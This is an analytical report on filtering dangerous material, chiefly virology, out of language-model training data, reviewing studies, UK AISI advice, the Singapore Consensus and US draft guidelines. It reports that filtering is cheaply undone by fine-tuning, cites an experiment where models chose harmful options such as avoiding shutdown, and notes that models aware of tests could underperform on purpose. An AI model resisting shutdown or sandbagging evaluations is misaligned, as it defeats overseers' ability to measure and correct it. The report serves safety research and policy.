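Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared filtering thresholds on a real dataset in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They scored the documents in C4, a large collection of English web text, with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. They then trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the documents that remained after filtering at three thresholds. The last two columns show how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic, according to the same classifier.

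| Documents removed | Documents kept | Toxic output after a harmless prompt | Toxic output after a toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

The mildest filter removed 15% of the documents and produced more than half of the improvement on harmless prompts. The model trained with the strictest filter predicted web text about as badly as a model a third of its size, and its accuracy at completing passages fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The models trained with the two milder filters predicted the least toxic text almost as well as the model trained on unfiltered data.

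The damage therefore came mainly from discarding 78% of the documents. A filter for biological weapons would need to remove far less. EleutherAI's filters removed less than a tenth and barely changed general performance. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result for a word filter that removed text about AI systems. The filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, and the final models had comparable scores on standard tests. The researchers still consider such a crude filter unsuitable for commercial training.

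The share of documents removed can understate the loss, though. The makers of C4 removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with and without this step. By its counts, the list removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word. A list of biological terms probably has the same bias against long documents, such as textbooks and review articles.

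### Many languages

On languages, the Report cites *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), which audits multilingual datasets collected from the web. The audit assesses the quality of those datasets and does not test how well a filter can find dangerous text in them. It is still relevant because a classifier for a language needs decent training examples in that language.

Most research on filtering avoids the problem by using English text. Welbl and colleagues noted that in 2021 Perspective API covered six languages besides English, out of more than 7,000 spoken. Coverage within English is also uneven. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 51.3% of the pages in C4 were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria 0.03%, although hosting location is only a rough guide to where authors live.

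This limit applies fully to technical subjects and may be worse for them. An English word list would miss a laboratory protocol in Russian, and a model that learned from the protocol could probably explain it in English. A model may need only a little foreign-language text to learn from it. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from short French passages in them.

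### Cultural bias

The word list used to filter C4 removed a disproportionate amount of text in African American English and text about gay and transgender people, according to Dodge and colleagues. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports a similar effect in trained models, which became worse at predicting harmless tweets that were in African American English or contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim" after several kinds of toxicity reduction. Toxicity classifiers are trained on data in which such words often appear in abuse, so they learn to associate the words themselves with toxicity.

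Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern. Their unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but their filtered models did worse on text about the women. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the text that the most strictly filtered model produced and the classifier scored as toxic. Human readers considered far less of the high-scoring text toxic than the scores implied.

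*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), the one recent study in the Report's list, is also about social groups. It applied seven filters to samples of web pages and counted whose names disappeared. One word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Filtering with Perspective API removed only 0.13% and 0.11%, so the size of the bias depends heavily on the filter.

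A virology filter's false positives should mostly be texts on immunology, public health and other subjects that share virology's vocabulary. There is no obvious reason why it would disproportionately remove text about women or gay people, but it could still have a social bias, because articles about outbreaks also describe the places where they happen. For example, one document that Rathi and Radford use to illustrate medical labelling is a news report on a skin disease spreading in Syria because of the war. Nobody seems to have measured whether filters for hazardous biology remove more text about some countries than others.

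Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that classifiers can disagree about which text is harmful, which probably matters more for technical subjects. Only 35.8% of the sentences flagged by one of their harmful-language classifiers were also flagged by another, so what counts as harmful depends partly on which classifier the developer chooses. They also found that filters for writing quality are no substitute for safety filters. A filter that preferred text resembling Wikipedia removed 15% of the sentences but kept about nine-tenths of the toxic ones. Quality filters could do even worse on weapons content, since a dangerous laboratory protocol may well be accurate and clearly written.

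### Harm that depends on context

Classifiers are trained on human judgements, which differ from person to person. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) describes two online studies in which participants with different backgrounds and politics rated posts for toxicity. More conservative participants, and those who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A filter trained on such ratings would reflect the raters' views.

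Judging whether a document is about virology is much less a matter of opinion, and politics should affect the answer less. But a document's subject is only an imperfect guide to how dangerous it is. Two biologists could agree that a paper describes how a virus spreads and disagree about whether it would help an attacker more than a vaccine developer. Expertise would matter more than identity in that judgment, and the harm would also depend on what else the reader knows.

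Rathi and Radford add that the text a classifier recognises as medical isn't necessarily the text that most improves a model's medical ability. Some influential passages may not mention medicine. More careful labelling would not solve this, because the labels record whether text is about medicine, not how much it improves that ability. They suggest filtering by measured influence on the model instead, but their experiments do not test this.

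### Comparing evidence about different filters

These limits apply to a different filter from the one that produced good results in EleutherAI's biology experiment. Weighing the two against each other probably exaggerates some drawbacks of a weapons filter, such as bias against minorities, and is little help in judging its most likely drawback, the loss of useful science.

The older studies are still relevant because their arithmetic holds and datasets have grown. But researchers may also be repeating one another's citations. EleutherAI's paper on filtering biology and the Report both cite studies by Ngo, Ziegler, Kreutzer and their colleagues on the difficulty of filtering, though none of the three teams tried to remove a technical subject. Rathi and Radford's medical experiments come closest to directly testing the limits of filtering such a subject.

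### Why nobody can certify a clean dataset

A developer cannot read hundreds of millions of documents, and a program that checks them may make the same mistakes as the filter. Having people review a random sample avoids this problem but takes enormous effort when hazardous documents are rare. If reviewers read *n* random documents and find nothing hazardous, they can be 95% confident that the true share of hazardous documents is below roughly 3/*n*.

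In the invented example, the middle threshold leaves about 99 million documents. To show that fewer than 500 of them are hazardous, experts would have to read about 600,000 without finding one. At five minutes each, that would take 50,000 hours, and hundreds of hazardous documents could still remain. Ziegler and colleagues had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. With 100,000 labelled examples, their best classifier had two misses and their worst had three.

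Reviewers can sample the removed documents to estimate how many were removed by mistake, as Ngo and colleagues did with eleven people. To find hazardous documents that the filter missed, they can read those that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely, or run a second filter of a different design and read what only one of the two flagged. A developer can also mix known hazardous documents into the data and count how many the filter catches, provided that they resemble the ones on the web. None of these checks proves that the filter removed everything on the subject. The most useful evidence comes from testing how much the finished model knows about the subject and how much further training an attacker needs to restore the rest.

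Outsiders can rarely do any of this. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers did not release what others would need to reproduce their filtering. Dodge and colleagues argue that anyone who publishes a dataset should document what it leaves out, and they released C4 both with and without its filters. If a filter removes documents about weapons, releasing both versions would give those documents to attackers. A developer could instead publish the filter's error rates and let a trusted outside body inspect the documents.

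## The UK AI Security Institute's research and advice

In August 2025, safeguards researchers at UK AISI named training data curation as one of the two most important ways to manage risks from open-weight models. In October 2026, researchers at the institute reported that filtering made protein models worse at viral biology, but that an attacker could undo this with less than $80 of computing. The institute's 2025 advice also listed three open problems in data curation, only one of which has been partly answered so far.

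### The 2025 toolkit

The UK AI Security Institute published *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* after a summer when developers released several open-weight reasoning models that nearly matched the best closed ones. The post covers eleven techniques. Some change the model, some surround it with other software ("scaffolding"), and the rest govern how a developer tests and releases it.

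| Type | Technique | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Training data curation | Keep the model's knowledge of harmful topics to a minimum |
| Model | Tamper-resistant fine-tuning | Suppress harmful capabilities in a way that survives modification |
| Model | Model provenance | Trace copies and modified versions of a model |
| Scaffolding | Data provenance | Mark AI-generated content so that others can recognise it |
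| Scaffolding | Monitoring and intervention | Check what goes into the model and what comes out |
| Procedure | Full-access audits | Measure the worst harm a modified model could do |
| Procedure | Transparency and documentation | Help outside researchers to study the model |
| Procedure | Staged deployment | Widen access step by step and watch for misuse |
| Procedure | Know your customer | Gather information on users and grant access selectively |
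| Procedure | Pulling and replacing | Slow the spread of a harmful model |
| Procedure | Keeping the weights closed | Avoid the risks of an open release |

Members of the institute's Safeguards team rated these techniques, which differ in effectiveness, robustness and how much more research they need. The ratings were the team's "best guess" at the time. Expert opinion is a reasonable basis for advice in a young field, but a high rating doesn't mean a technique beat the others in a common test. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes the existing tests of tampering as a patchwork whose results are hard to compare.

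The raters also had little evidence from commercial models. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had reported looking into filtering, but the public did not know how they did it or how well it worked. To support its view of data curation, the post cites the institute's own *Deep Ignorance* study and Anthropic's experiment, in which filtering lowered scores on weapons questions by about three percentage points.

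The team singled out data curation for reducing the risk of a release and full-access audits for measuring it. In such an audit, testers get the weights and fine-tune the model as an attacker would, to find out the worst it can do. The two complement each other because nobody can inspect a whole dataset, but an audit shows whether the filter worked. Few developers had done these audits, though. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model whose developer was known to have reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

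The Safeguards team attached a caveat to its choice. Other techniques also help, and future research could change the judgement.

### A test on protein models

Some of that research came from the institute itself. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences the way a chatbot learns from text. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a virus. Seven of the paper's twelve authors work at UK AISI.

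They pretrained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on unfiltered data and on data with viral proteins removed. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the entries. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8%.

On average, filtering had the intended effect. In the largest model, removing all viral proteins lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations by 0.124 and left predictions for non-viral proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size.

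The effect varied widely between virus families, however. The researchers could be confident of a drop only for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the influenza family, the correlation fell by only 0.018, so the filter did almost nothing to limit mutation prediction. On a related test, filtering reduced performance most for the families on which the unfiltered model did best, so the drops for other families may have been small partly because there was little ability to remove.

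The protection was also cheap to remove. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the average performance of every model the researchers attacked. In the most expensive case, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. Both the cost and the share of the pretraining data that an attacker needed rose with model size. Rathi and Radford had found that this share fell as language models grew. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but the models they tested were too small to show this.

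They also put a price on undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance*. They read that study's 17 hours on two H200 chips as covering four fine-tuning runs, so one run takes

17 × 2 ÷ 4 = 8.5 chip-hours,

which they round up to about 10, or $50 at $5 an hour. From this they conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. "Reversing" is too strong, because that attack narrowed the gap to the unfiltered model without closing it. The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset, which is likelier for proteins, whose sequences are mostly public, than for weapons knowledge.

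On its blog, AISI summarized the protein study by calling filtering effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The 2025 post was much more positive, describing filtering as a way to build "tamper-resistant safeguards" into models. The two statements are compatible because the first is about how much effort it takes to undo filtering, and the second is mostly about how filtering compares with other safeguards. Maiwald and colleagues still consider strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard developed so far. They suggest that developers may also need to control access to the models, or to the data an attacker would need for fine-tuning.

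The study also comes close to varying only the breadth of the filter, an experiment nobody has run on text. In the second-largest models, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but raised the prediction error on viral proteins by only 1.6 times as much. Removing some virus families had little effect on the others. So for proteins, a narrow filter gets much of the benefit of a broad one, which fits poorly with the Report's view that filtering works better on broad domains. A narrow filter may still be easier to undo, since the published figures on the effort needed to undo filtering are for models trained without any viral proteins.

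### How training data produces capabilities

The first open problem in the institute's post is how the contents of training data lead to harmful capabilities. It reappears almost word for word in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, in which Stephen Casper and 21 co-authors list 16 problems. The paper takes its categories partly from the institute's toolkit, but it keeps only the technical safeguards that matter specifically for open weights and narrows full-access audits to tests of tampering.

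They break the problem into questions that an experiment could answer: whether a model can acquire a dangerous ability from documents that the filter approved, whether filtering one subject changes what the model can do in another, how much data this takes, and whether the answer changes with scale. The first question is serious for any filter because language models can infer general facts from scattered hints. In *Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) also leave open which features of a dataset produce which capability.

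The protein study contains a partial answer to the first question. The researchers fine-tuned a large filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral measurements, the same training closed 33% of the gap. So training on harmless data can restore some of an ability that filtering removed. But the unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed well ahead.

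For text, the clearest evidence is about behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining*, which has a co-author at UK AISI, tested whether training on text about AI systems affects how a model acts when told it is an AI. The researchers gave 6.9-billion-parameter models short scenarios with two options, one of them harmful but useful to an AI pursuing its own ends, such as avoiding shutdown. They compared a model trained on ordinary web text with one trained without most discussion of AI, and with two for which about 1% of the training data was invented documents showing AI systems behaving well or badly.

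| Training data | Harmful choices, scenarios covered by the invented documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering clearly helped, but adding good examples helped far more, and doing both was about as good as adding examples alone. The advantage of the good examples survived later training in helpfulness and safety. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. These choices were between two written options, so they may be weak evidence of what a capable system would do with real tools. The experiment tested what a model is inclined to do, so it does not answer the question about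 dangerous capabilities.

### Teaching a model false information

The institute's second open problem is how to teach a model incorrect information about harmful topics, so that an attacker gets instructions that don't work. Its researchers had already tried this in *Deep Ignorance*, without convincing success.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats this as part of the wider problem of changing a model's beliefs without side effects. Its example is a model that has learned wrong information about how to obtain child sexual abuse material. The paper cites *Deep Ignorance* on the difficulty of doing this at scale. It adds that an implanted belief may not hold up when a user asks about it differently, and that changing one fact can disturb others that depend on it.

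Both documents discuss how to do this, but not whether a developer should. It seems easy to justify for abuse material, since no ordinary user needs accurate answers there. In virology, a student or vaccine researcher could receive the same false answer as an attacker and have no way to tell that it is false. A filtered model with no knowledge of the subject is safer for them than one that gives false answers confidently.

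The institute seems to have stopped working on this problem. None of the posts AISI lists up to late October 2026 has a title about it, though this is weak evidence because the institute keeps some of its work private.

### What happens inside an ignorant model

The third problem, which mechanisms underlie a model's ignorance, has no separate entry among the 16 and comes up only as a suggestion for unlearning. If researchers understood how a model that never learned a subject differs from one that did, they could try to train the second to resemble the first. *Deep Ignorance* supplied a set of models that differ mainly in their data, which makes such a comparison possible.

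A low test score does not prove that a model lacks the filtered knowledge. Tests of Evo 2 found traces of filtered knowledge in the model's internal activity, while in *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on Wikipedia did not restore any. Neither result shows how missing knowledge differs from hidden knowledge inside a model.

Casper's list also includes the more practical question of how much a model's ignorance matters once it can search the web. Human experts find answers in their own field faster than novices do, because they know what to look for and which sources to distrust. The same may be true of models, in which case filtering would still slow down a model with a search tool. The co-authors knew of no direct test of this in large models. This question may be the most useful of the unsolved problems, because the answer would show how much protection filtering gives when people use AI as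 they do now.

### The research agenda and the grants

Filtering entered the institute's published plans in 2025. In March, AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* listed misuse of open-weight models as one of three challenges for its safeguards work but did not mention training data. In *Our Research Agenda*, published in May, the institute said it wanted filtering methods that remove "a narrow harmful capability" without degrading others. It also wanted to know whether any feasible protections for open-weight models exist.

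*Deep Ignorance*, published three months later, answered a slightly easier question than the agenda's. It removed a fairly broad area of biology and mainly checked that unrelated abilities remained. The protein study is closer to the agenda's question because it compares narrow filters with broad ones. The agenda omits the details of the institute's work on dual-use science, which probably includes much of its work on biological weapons, so the institute's published papers may give an incomplete picture of its research.

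The institute's grants are a poor fit for this kind of research. According to AISI's *Grants*, the Challenge Fund pays £50,000 to £200,000 per project. Even the maximum would not have covered the $476,000 computing contract for the *Deep Ignorance* pretraining runs, although the institute can sometimes provide computing as well.

The Alignment Project is much larger, with £27 million from governments, charities and companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. But AISI's *Our priority research areas* limits it to risks from misaligned AI systems, which themselves act against people's interests, so it does not cover keeping weapons knowledge from a human attacker. One of the first 60 projects concerns training data. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* explains that the non-profit LawZero is building a system that tracks where web data comes from and how trustworthy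 it is, partly so that the model picks up fewer bad habits from human writing. The institute planned to open another round in the summer of 2026, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme that year as unlikely, while promising other academic grants.

UK AISI's most direct support for pretraining research went to Geodesic Research, the small British non-profit behind *Alignment Pretraining*. On its Manifund fundraising page, Geodesic reports about $500,000 worth of computing from the institute for early 2026. The institute had earlier given Geodesic's two founders a $124,660 project grant. Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, now leads Geodesic's work on pretraining.

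The known grants for work on training data therefore mainly fund efforts to shape how models behave. The institute has continued to study the removal of dangerous knowledge, but its own staff do most of that work.

### Researcher, adviser and secretariat

UK AISI helped to run the main experiment on filtering, used the results to advise developers, and provides part of the secretariat for the Report that assesses the experiment. EleutherAI and its partners released the first version of the study, *Deep Ignorance*, in August 2025. Seven of its ten researchers gave UK AISI as an affiliation, and the other three were from EleutherAI. The University of Oxford presented the study as a collaboration of three institutions, but both of the Oxford researchers were also at UK AISI.

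Stephen Casper shared first authorship of the paper with O'Brien and also belongs to the Report's writing group. The paper lists Casper under UK AISI, but the November 2025 update lists Casper under the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so people who read only the Report would not learn of Casper's connection to UK AISI. The update names eight people from UK AISI and five from Mila as its secretariat.

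Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Report, co-wrote Casper's list of open problems, as did four people whose affiliation the paper gives as UK AISI. Bengio also founded LawZero, which receives money from the institute's Alignment Project. The Report's contributor list gives his LawZero affiliation, and the grant is unrelated to weapons filtering. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the shortlisted proposals.

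Much of this overlap exists because few people had worked on tampering with open-weight models by 2025. A report that excluded all of them would have been less well informed. But overlap can still unintentionally affect which studies writers notice, how much weight they give them and how generously they describe the results. Casper's list comes from the same circle of people as the Report and the institute's post, so it adds little independent support for filtering.

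Outside review is one check, because the Report's reviewers had no reason to favour this study and could question the wording. But reviewing a long survey doesn't involve repeating the experiments it cites.

*Deep Ignorance* allows a stronger check because its team published the models, data and code. If Maiwald and colleagues are right about the cost, anyone with suitable papers could repeat the fine-tuning attack for about $50, or try a better one. Repeating the pretraining would still be expensive. The protein study is harder to check because its researchers withheld the models, filtered data and fine-tuning code, judging that these could help an attacker. An outsider would have to train everything again.

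Claims have to be checked against the evidence, because the overlap cannot show that they are wrong, and the mistakes do not all point in one direction. The Report did not repeat the institute's overstatement about side effects. Its November update mistakenly cited OpenAI's gpt-oss study in favour of filtering, which might look like favouritism. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, with Casper as first author, avoids that error, so the error probably has a more ordinary explanation. The institute also published the protein results, which make its earlier advice look less reassuring.

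The "10 times" figure is more troubling because the institute's post gives it without a unit, as do Oxford's press release and the Report. A writer with no connection to the study might have asked what the unit was. Independent work is the best test of the figure, and the two teams that filtered medical text found document filters much easier to undo. Their experiments were too different to refute *Deep Ignorance*, but they are a good reason not to apply its figure to filtering in general.

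## Other institutes and joint research agendas

In 2025 the Singapore Consensus, an international list of research priorities in AI safety, treated filtering as an unsolved research problem. The 2026 edition calls training data curation the safeguard that is hardest to remove from an open-weight model, and proposes that developers share their filters. The American institute was less enthusiastic. In 2024 it listed filtering as one option among many, and in January 2025 it added three reasons why filtering might not prevent biological and chemical misuse.

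### The 2025 Singapore Consensus

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to discuss a draft by eight academics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. After several rounds of comments, the draft became *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which excludes policy and sets out research topics in three areas: assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling systems in use.

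The agenda covers training data under building safer systems. Song and colleagues wrote that harmful pretraining data sometimes makes a model safer and sometimes less safe, and asked for research on how a dataset's contents affect a model's behavior. They listed four obstacles to better curation: the size of the datasets, the difficulty of filtering, the many languages of the internet and the loss of data quality. They did not say that filtering works, and they had little evidence either way about weapons knowledge because *Deep Ignorance* came out four months after the meeting.

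Filtering is also missing from Song and colleagues' proposal to build models that lack risky knowledge, though it would fit well there. The methods they named were unlearning and distillation, in which one model learns from another. They noted that a few dozen steps of fine-tuning could often undo the best defences against tampering. They suggested new approaches to pretraining, without specifying any, and teaching models false information about dangerous topics.

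### The 2026 edition

The second meeting took place in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. The resulting document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, is much more favourable to data curation. It now puts curation first among the ways to limit harmful capabilities and adds unlearning. In a summary for policymakers, it describes the curation and filtering of training data as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release".

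A policymaker can't tell from this ranking how hard the stripping is. The results of UK AISI's protein study, published three months later, matched the ranking, but the filtering took few resources to undo.

*Deep Ignorance* is again the main evidence. The 2026 edition says filtering makes a model more than 10 times as resistant to learning the missing subject through fine-tuning as defences added after training do. This is clearer than the Report's version because it specifies what the model resists, but, like the Report, it doesn't give the unit in which resistance is measured.

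The contributors listed as open questions which capabilities curation works for, how to do it at scale, and how training data gives rise to capabilities. They asked for filters that remove few harmless documents, miss few dangerous ones and work in many languages. They also asked for better ways to trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples, which developers would need for the filtering by influence that Rathi and Radford suggest.

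These questions closely resemble those in UK AISI's advice and in Stephen Casper's list of open problems. Casper helped coordinate the writing of the 2025 Consensus and was a lead writer of the 2026 edition, and Bengio sat on both committees. The 2026 edition describes itself as a complement to the Report and draws on it. The Consensus is therefore not a separate assessment of the evidence, though it carries some weight because dozens of other experts had the chance to object.

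### Sharing filters

The newest proposal in the 2026 edition is for developers to share filters that remove harmful material, such as child sexual abuse images and protocols for making biological weapons, from training data. The contributors call this an "area of mutual interest", meaning work on which competitors can cooperate with little downside, as Boeing and Airbus do on aviation safety. They argue that filters are easy to share and that no developer benefits from training on such material.

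The argument is convincing for abuse images, which have no legitimate use in training. The contributors consider the science in this area fairly mature and see standards and adoption as the main obstacles. A shared filter would help with both.

The aviation comparison is weaker for biology. No developer needs a weapons protocol, but a filter that catches most of them also removes a lot of ordinary science, as the word list in *Deep Ignorance* did. A developer who adopted such a filter would give up some knowledge of biology that a competitor might keep, which is a bigger disadvantage than the comparison suggests.

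If the designers of a shared filter overlooked an obscure technique, the models of every developer using the filter could learn that technique, whereas separately designed filters would probably miss different things. But many developers don't employ anyone who could design a good virology filter, so without a shared one they may have no filter at all. Developers could reduce the problem by using the shared filter as a minimum and adding their own.

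### The American draft guidelines

In the first draft of its voluntary guidelines for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests excluding training data that could give a model capabilities open to misuse, such as biological sequence data or known abuse images. The suggestion appears in an appendix of example safeguards. The institute kept it in a second draft, published under the same title in 2025, and added an appendix on chemical and biological misuse, which says that filtering out material such as viral and toxin data, along with refusal training, "may help reduce some risks". In both drafts, the institute also asks developers to publish their data-filtering criteria where possible. The public could comment on the second draft until 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for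 Dual-Use Foundation Models*. That draft cited President Biden's executive order on AI as part of its mandate, but President Trump revoked the order in the month the draft came out.

The second draft's three reservations have held up well, considering that the institute wrote them before most of the relevant experiments:

- A model may do well on biological tasks that its training data did not cover, because it can generalise from neighbouring subjects. UK AISI's protein study later found this effect.
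- Someone who steals the weights can fine-tune the model on the excluded data. With an open-weight model, nobody even has to steal them.
- Filtering may get in the way of researchers with legitimate uses for the knowledge. This is still the least studied of the three.

The draft also has an appendix on cyber attacks, whose discussion of how to manage dual-use capabilities covers refusals, user accounts, staged releases and watermarks, but not training data. The institute did not explain the difference, but it pointed out that malicious and legitimate cyber tasks look very similar, which would also be a problem for a data filter.

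### Recommended practice or research question

Among the institutes discussed here, the strongest backing for filtering came from UK AISI's safeguards team, which singled out data curation for open-weight models. The American institute treated filtering as optional, to be used only with evidence that it works. The Singapore Consensus makes filtering a research priority, and its 2026 edition describes itself as "not a policy document".

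The American caution shouldn't be read as disagreement with the British view. Both drafts predate *Deep Ignorance*, and an institute that had seen those results might have written more favorably about filtering. The drafts also cover closed models, for which filtering has less of an advantage.

The views of other governments' institutes are harder to determine. Staff from the Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean institutes contributed to the 2025 Consensus, as did people from France's INESIA and the EU AI Office. The 2026 list again includes the Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU AI Office, along with India's Ministry of Electronics and IT and the French research institute Inria. Canada's best-known participants came from Mila, a research institute rather than a government body. Neither list includes anyone from the American institute.

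None of this commits an institution to a view on filtering. The 2025 contributors took part "in their individual capacities", and someone who commented on a long document about AI safety may have had no opinion on its two paragraphs about training data. The Consensus also came from a conference, not from the international network through which the institutes cooperate. Singapore has the closest connection to it, because its Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, supplied members of the 2026 steering committee, writing team and secretariat. Even so, helping to organise a list of research priorities does not amount to advising developers to filter.

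### Can an institute's tests detect filtering?

Institutes mostly test what a model does. The Singapore institute's web page for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also lists a test, run jointly with its South Korean counterpart, of whether AI agents can do routine office work without leaking data. Models did better on DNA and protein tasks when they had access to programming tools in early joint tests by the American and British institutes. Such results do not show what the developer removed from the training data.

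The American draft takes the same approach. It describes six settings for testing a model, from written questions to a physical laboratory, and all of them measure performance. The institute mentions training data mainly when it advises evaluators to check that the model hasn't already seen the test questions, and when it asks developers to disclose their filtering criteria.

The 2026 Consensus recommends testing open-weight models by fine-tuning them for harm, as in UK AISI's full-access audits. It says this is uncommon and that researchers don't yet know how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

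If an evaluator finds that a model gives no useful help with dangerous virology, the developer may have filtered the data, trained the model to refuse, or used a method such as circuit breaking. The results of *Deep Ignorance* suggest a way to tell these apart. In the table, the entries for circuit breaking and filtering are based on those results, while those for refusal training are inferred from how the method works.

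| Test | Refusal training | Circuit breaking | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask harmless factual questions about the subject | Mostly right | Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong |
| Ask again with the answer included in the prompt | Mostly right | Mostly wrong | Mostly right |
| Fine-tune on unrelated text, then ask without the answer | Mostly right | Mostly right | Mostly wrong |

The first two tests only require sending the model questions, so an institute could also run them on a closed model. The third requires the weights or a fine-tuning service. It is the most direct test of whether the knowledge is in the model, as the Wikipedia training in *Deep Ignorance* showed.

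Real models would not fit the table so neatly, because a developer may combine all three methods and a filter usually leaves some knowledge behind. The 2026 Consensus also reports that some models recognise when they are being tested. Such models could in principle underperform on purpose. Fine-tuning may expose deliberate underperformance, but an evaluator can't be sure that it has.

A model may clearly lack the knowledge even if its training data was not filtered. It may be too small to have learned the subject, or its developer may have trained it mostly on computer code. One clue to filtering would be an unusual gap between related subjects. A weak model should do poorly in both general biology and virology, so a model that does very well in the first and close to chance in the second has probably had something removed.

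The best comparison for a model trained on filtered data would be an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. The American draft recommends testing models with and without their safeguards. This is straightforward for a content filter, which the developer can switch off, but a data filter can't be switched off after training, and few developers would pay to pretrain a large model twice just for a test. As an alternative, the draft suggests comparing the model with a similar one whose abilities are better understood, but OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini showed that a close enough match is hard to find.

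An evaluator therefore needs the developer's records to check what the filter actually removed. Published criteria show only what the developer meant to remove. The evaluator would also need the filter's error rates, samples of the removed and retained documents, and confirmation that the developer used the filtered dataset for the model in question. An open-weight model's published weights contain none of this information.

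The 2026 Consensus describes secure facilities that could give outsiders this kind of access, ideally without revealing the developer's secrets to the evaluator or the evaluator's tests to the developer. Its contributors believe such facilities are technically possible, but say that developers and evaluators are not doing all that the technology allows.

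## How developers and regulators use these assessments

Several large developers filter dangerous material out of their training data, and the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI lists filtering as an example of a safety measure. Most of this happened before the Report first assessed pretraining data filtering in November 2025. By then OpenAI had released a filtered open-weight model and the EU had published its code.

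A developer's or regulator's document may cite the Report or an institute as a reason to filter. It may call for filtering without citing either, whether or not its writers had read their assessments. Or it may describe a practice that developers had already adopted before the Report or an institute recorded it. These cases are easy to confuse in hindsight because the document and the assessment agree in all three. A citation would be the best evidence that an assessment changed what someone did, but the filters and rules below include no clear example of one.

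### What developers disclose

When the UK AI Security Institute recommended data curation in August 2025, it noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had already reported looking into filtering. OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o mentions classifiers that remove pretraining data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as abuse images and hateful text. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models describes dropping websites ranked as harmful under the company's safety standards. Google's model card for Gemma 3, an open-weight model from March 2025, mentions filtering out child sexual abuse material and some personal data, as well as more general safety filtering.

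These passages are only a sentence or two long and don't give the threshold, the error rates or a comparison with an unfiltered model. The institute's complaint that outsiders don't know the methods or how well they work therefore seems fair. The three companies also describe different things. Only OpenAI's passage is explicitly about weapons, and knowing that a developer removed adult websites doesn't help a reader judge how much virology its model has learned.

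OpenAI disclosed more about gpt-oss, which reused the GPT-4o filters. The disclosure included a comparison in which OpenAI's researchers found no effect from removing the biology data. Bengio and colleagues mention gpt-oss as an example of protective techniques "now being adopted in real-world releases", but they don't specify which techniques OpenAI used or mention the comparison.

A regulator might cite the Report as evidence that developers accept filtering, and other developers might then start filtering to satisfy the regulator. One company's 2024 decision would then look like an international consensus, even though there would be no new evidence that the filter works.

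### Why filtering is missing from safety frameworks

Most leading developers publish a safety framework that describes how they will respond as their models become more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues summarise the frameworks of 12 companies in a table. It lists responses including tighter security, monitoring, restricted access and halting development, but not filtering training data. The table has only a few lines for each company, so the full frameworks may contain more.

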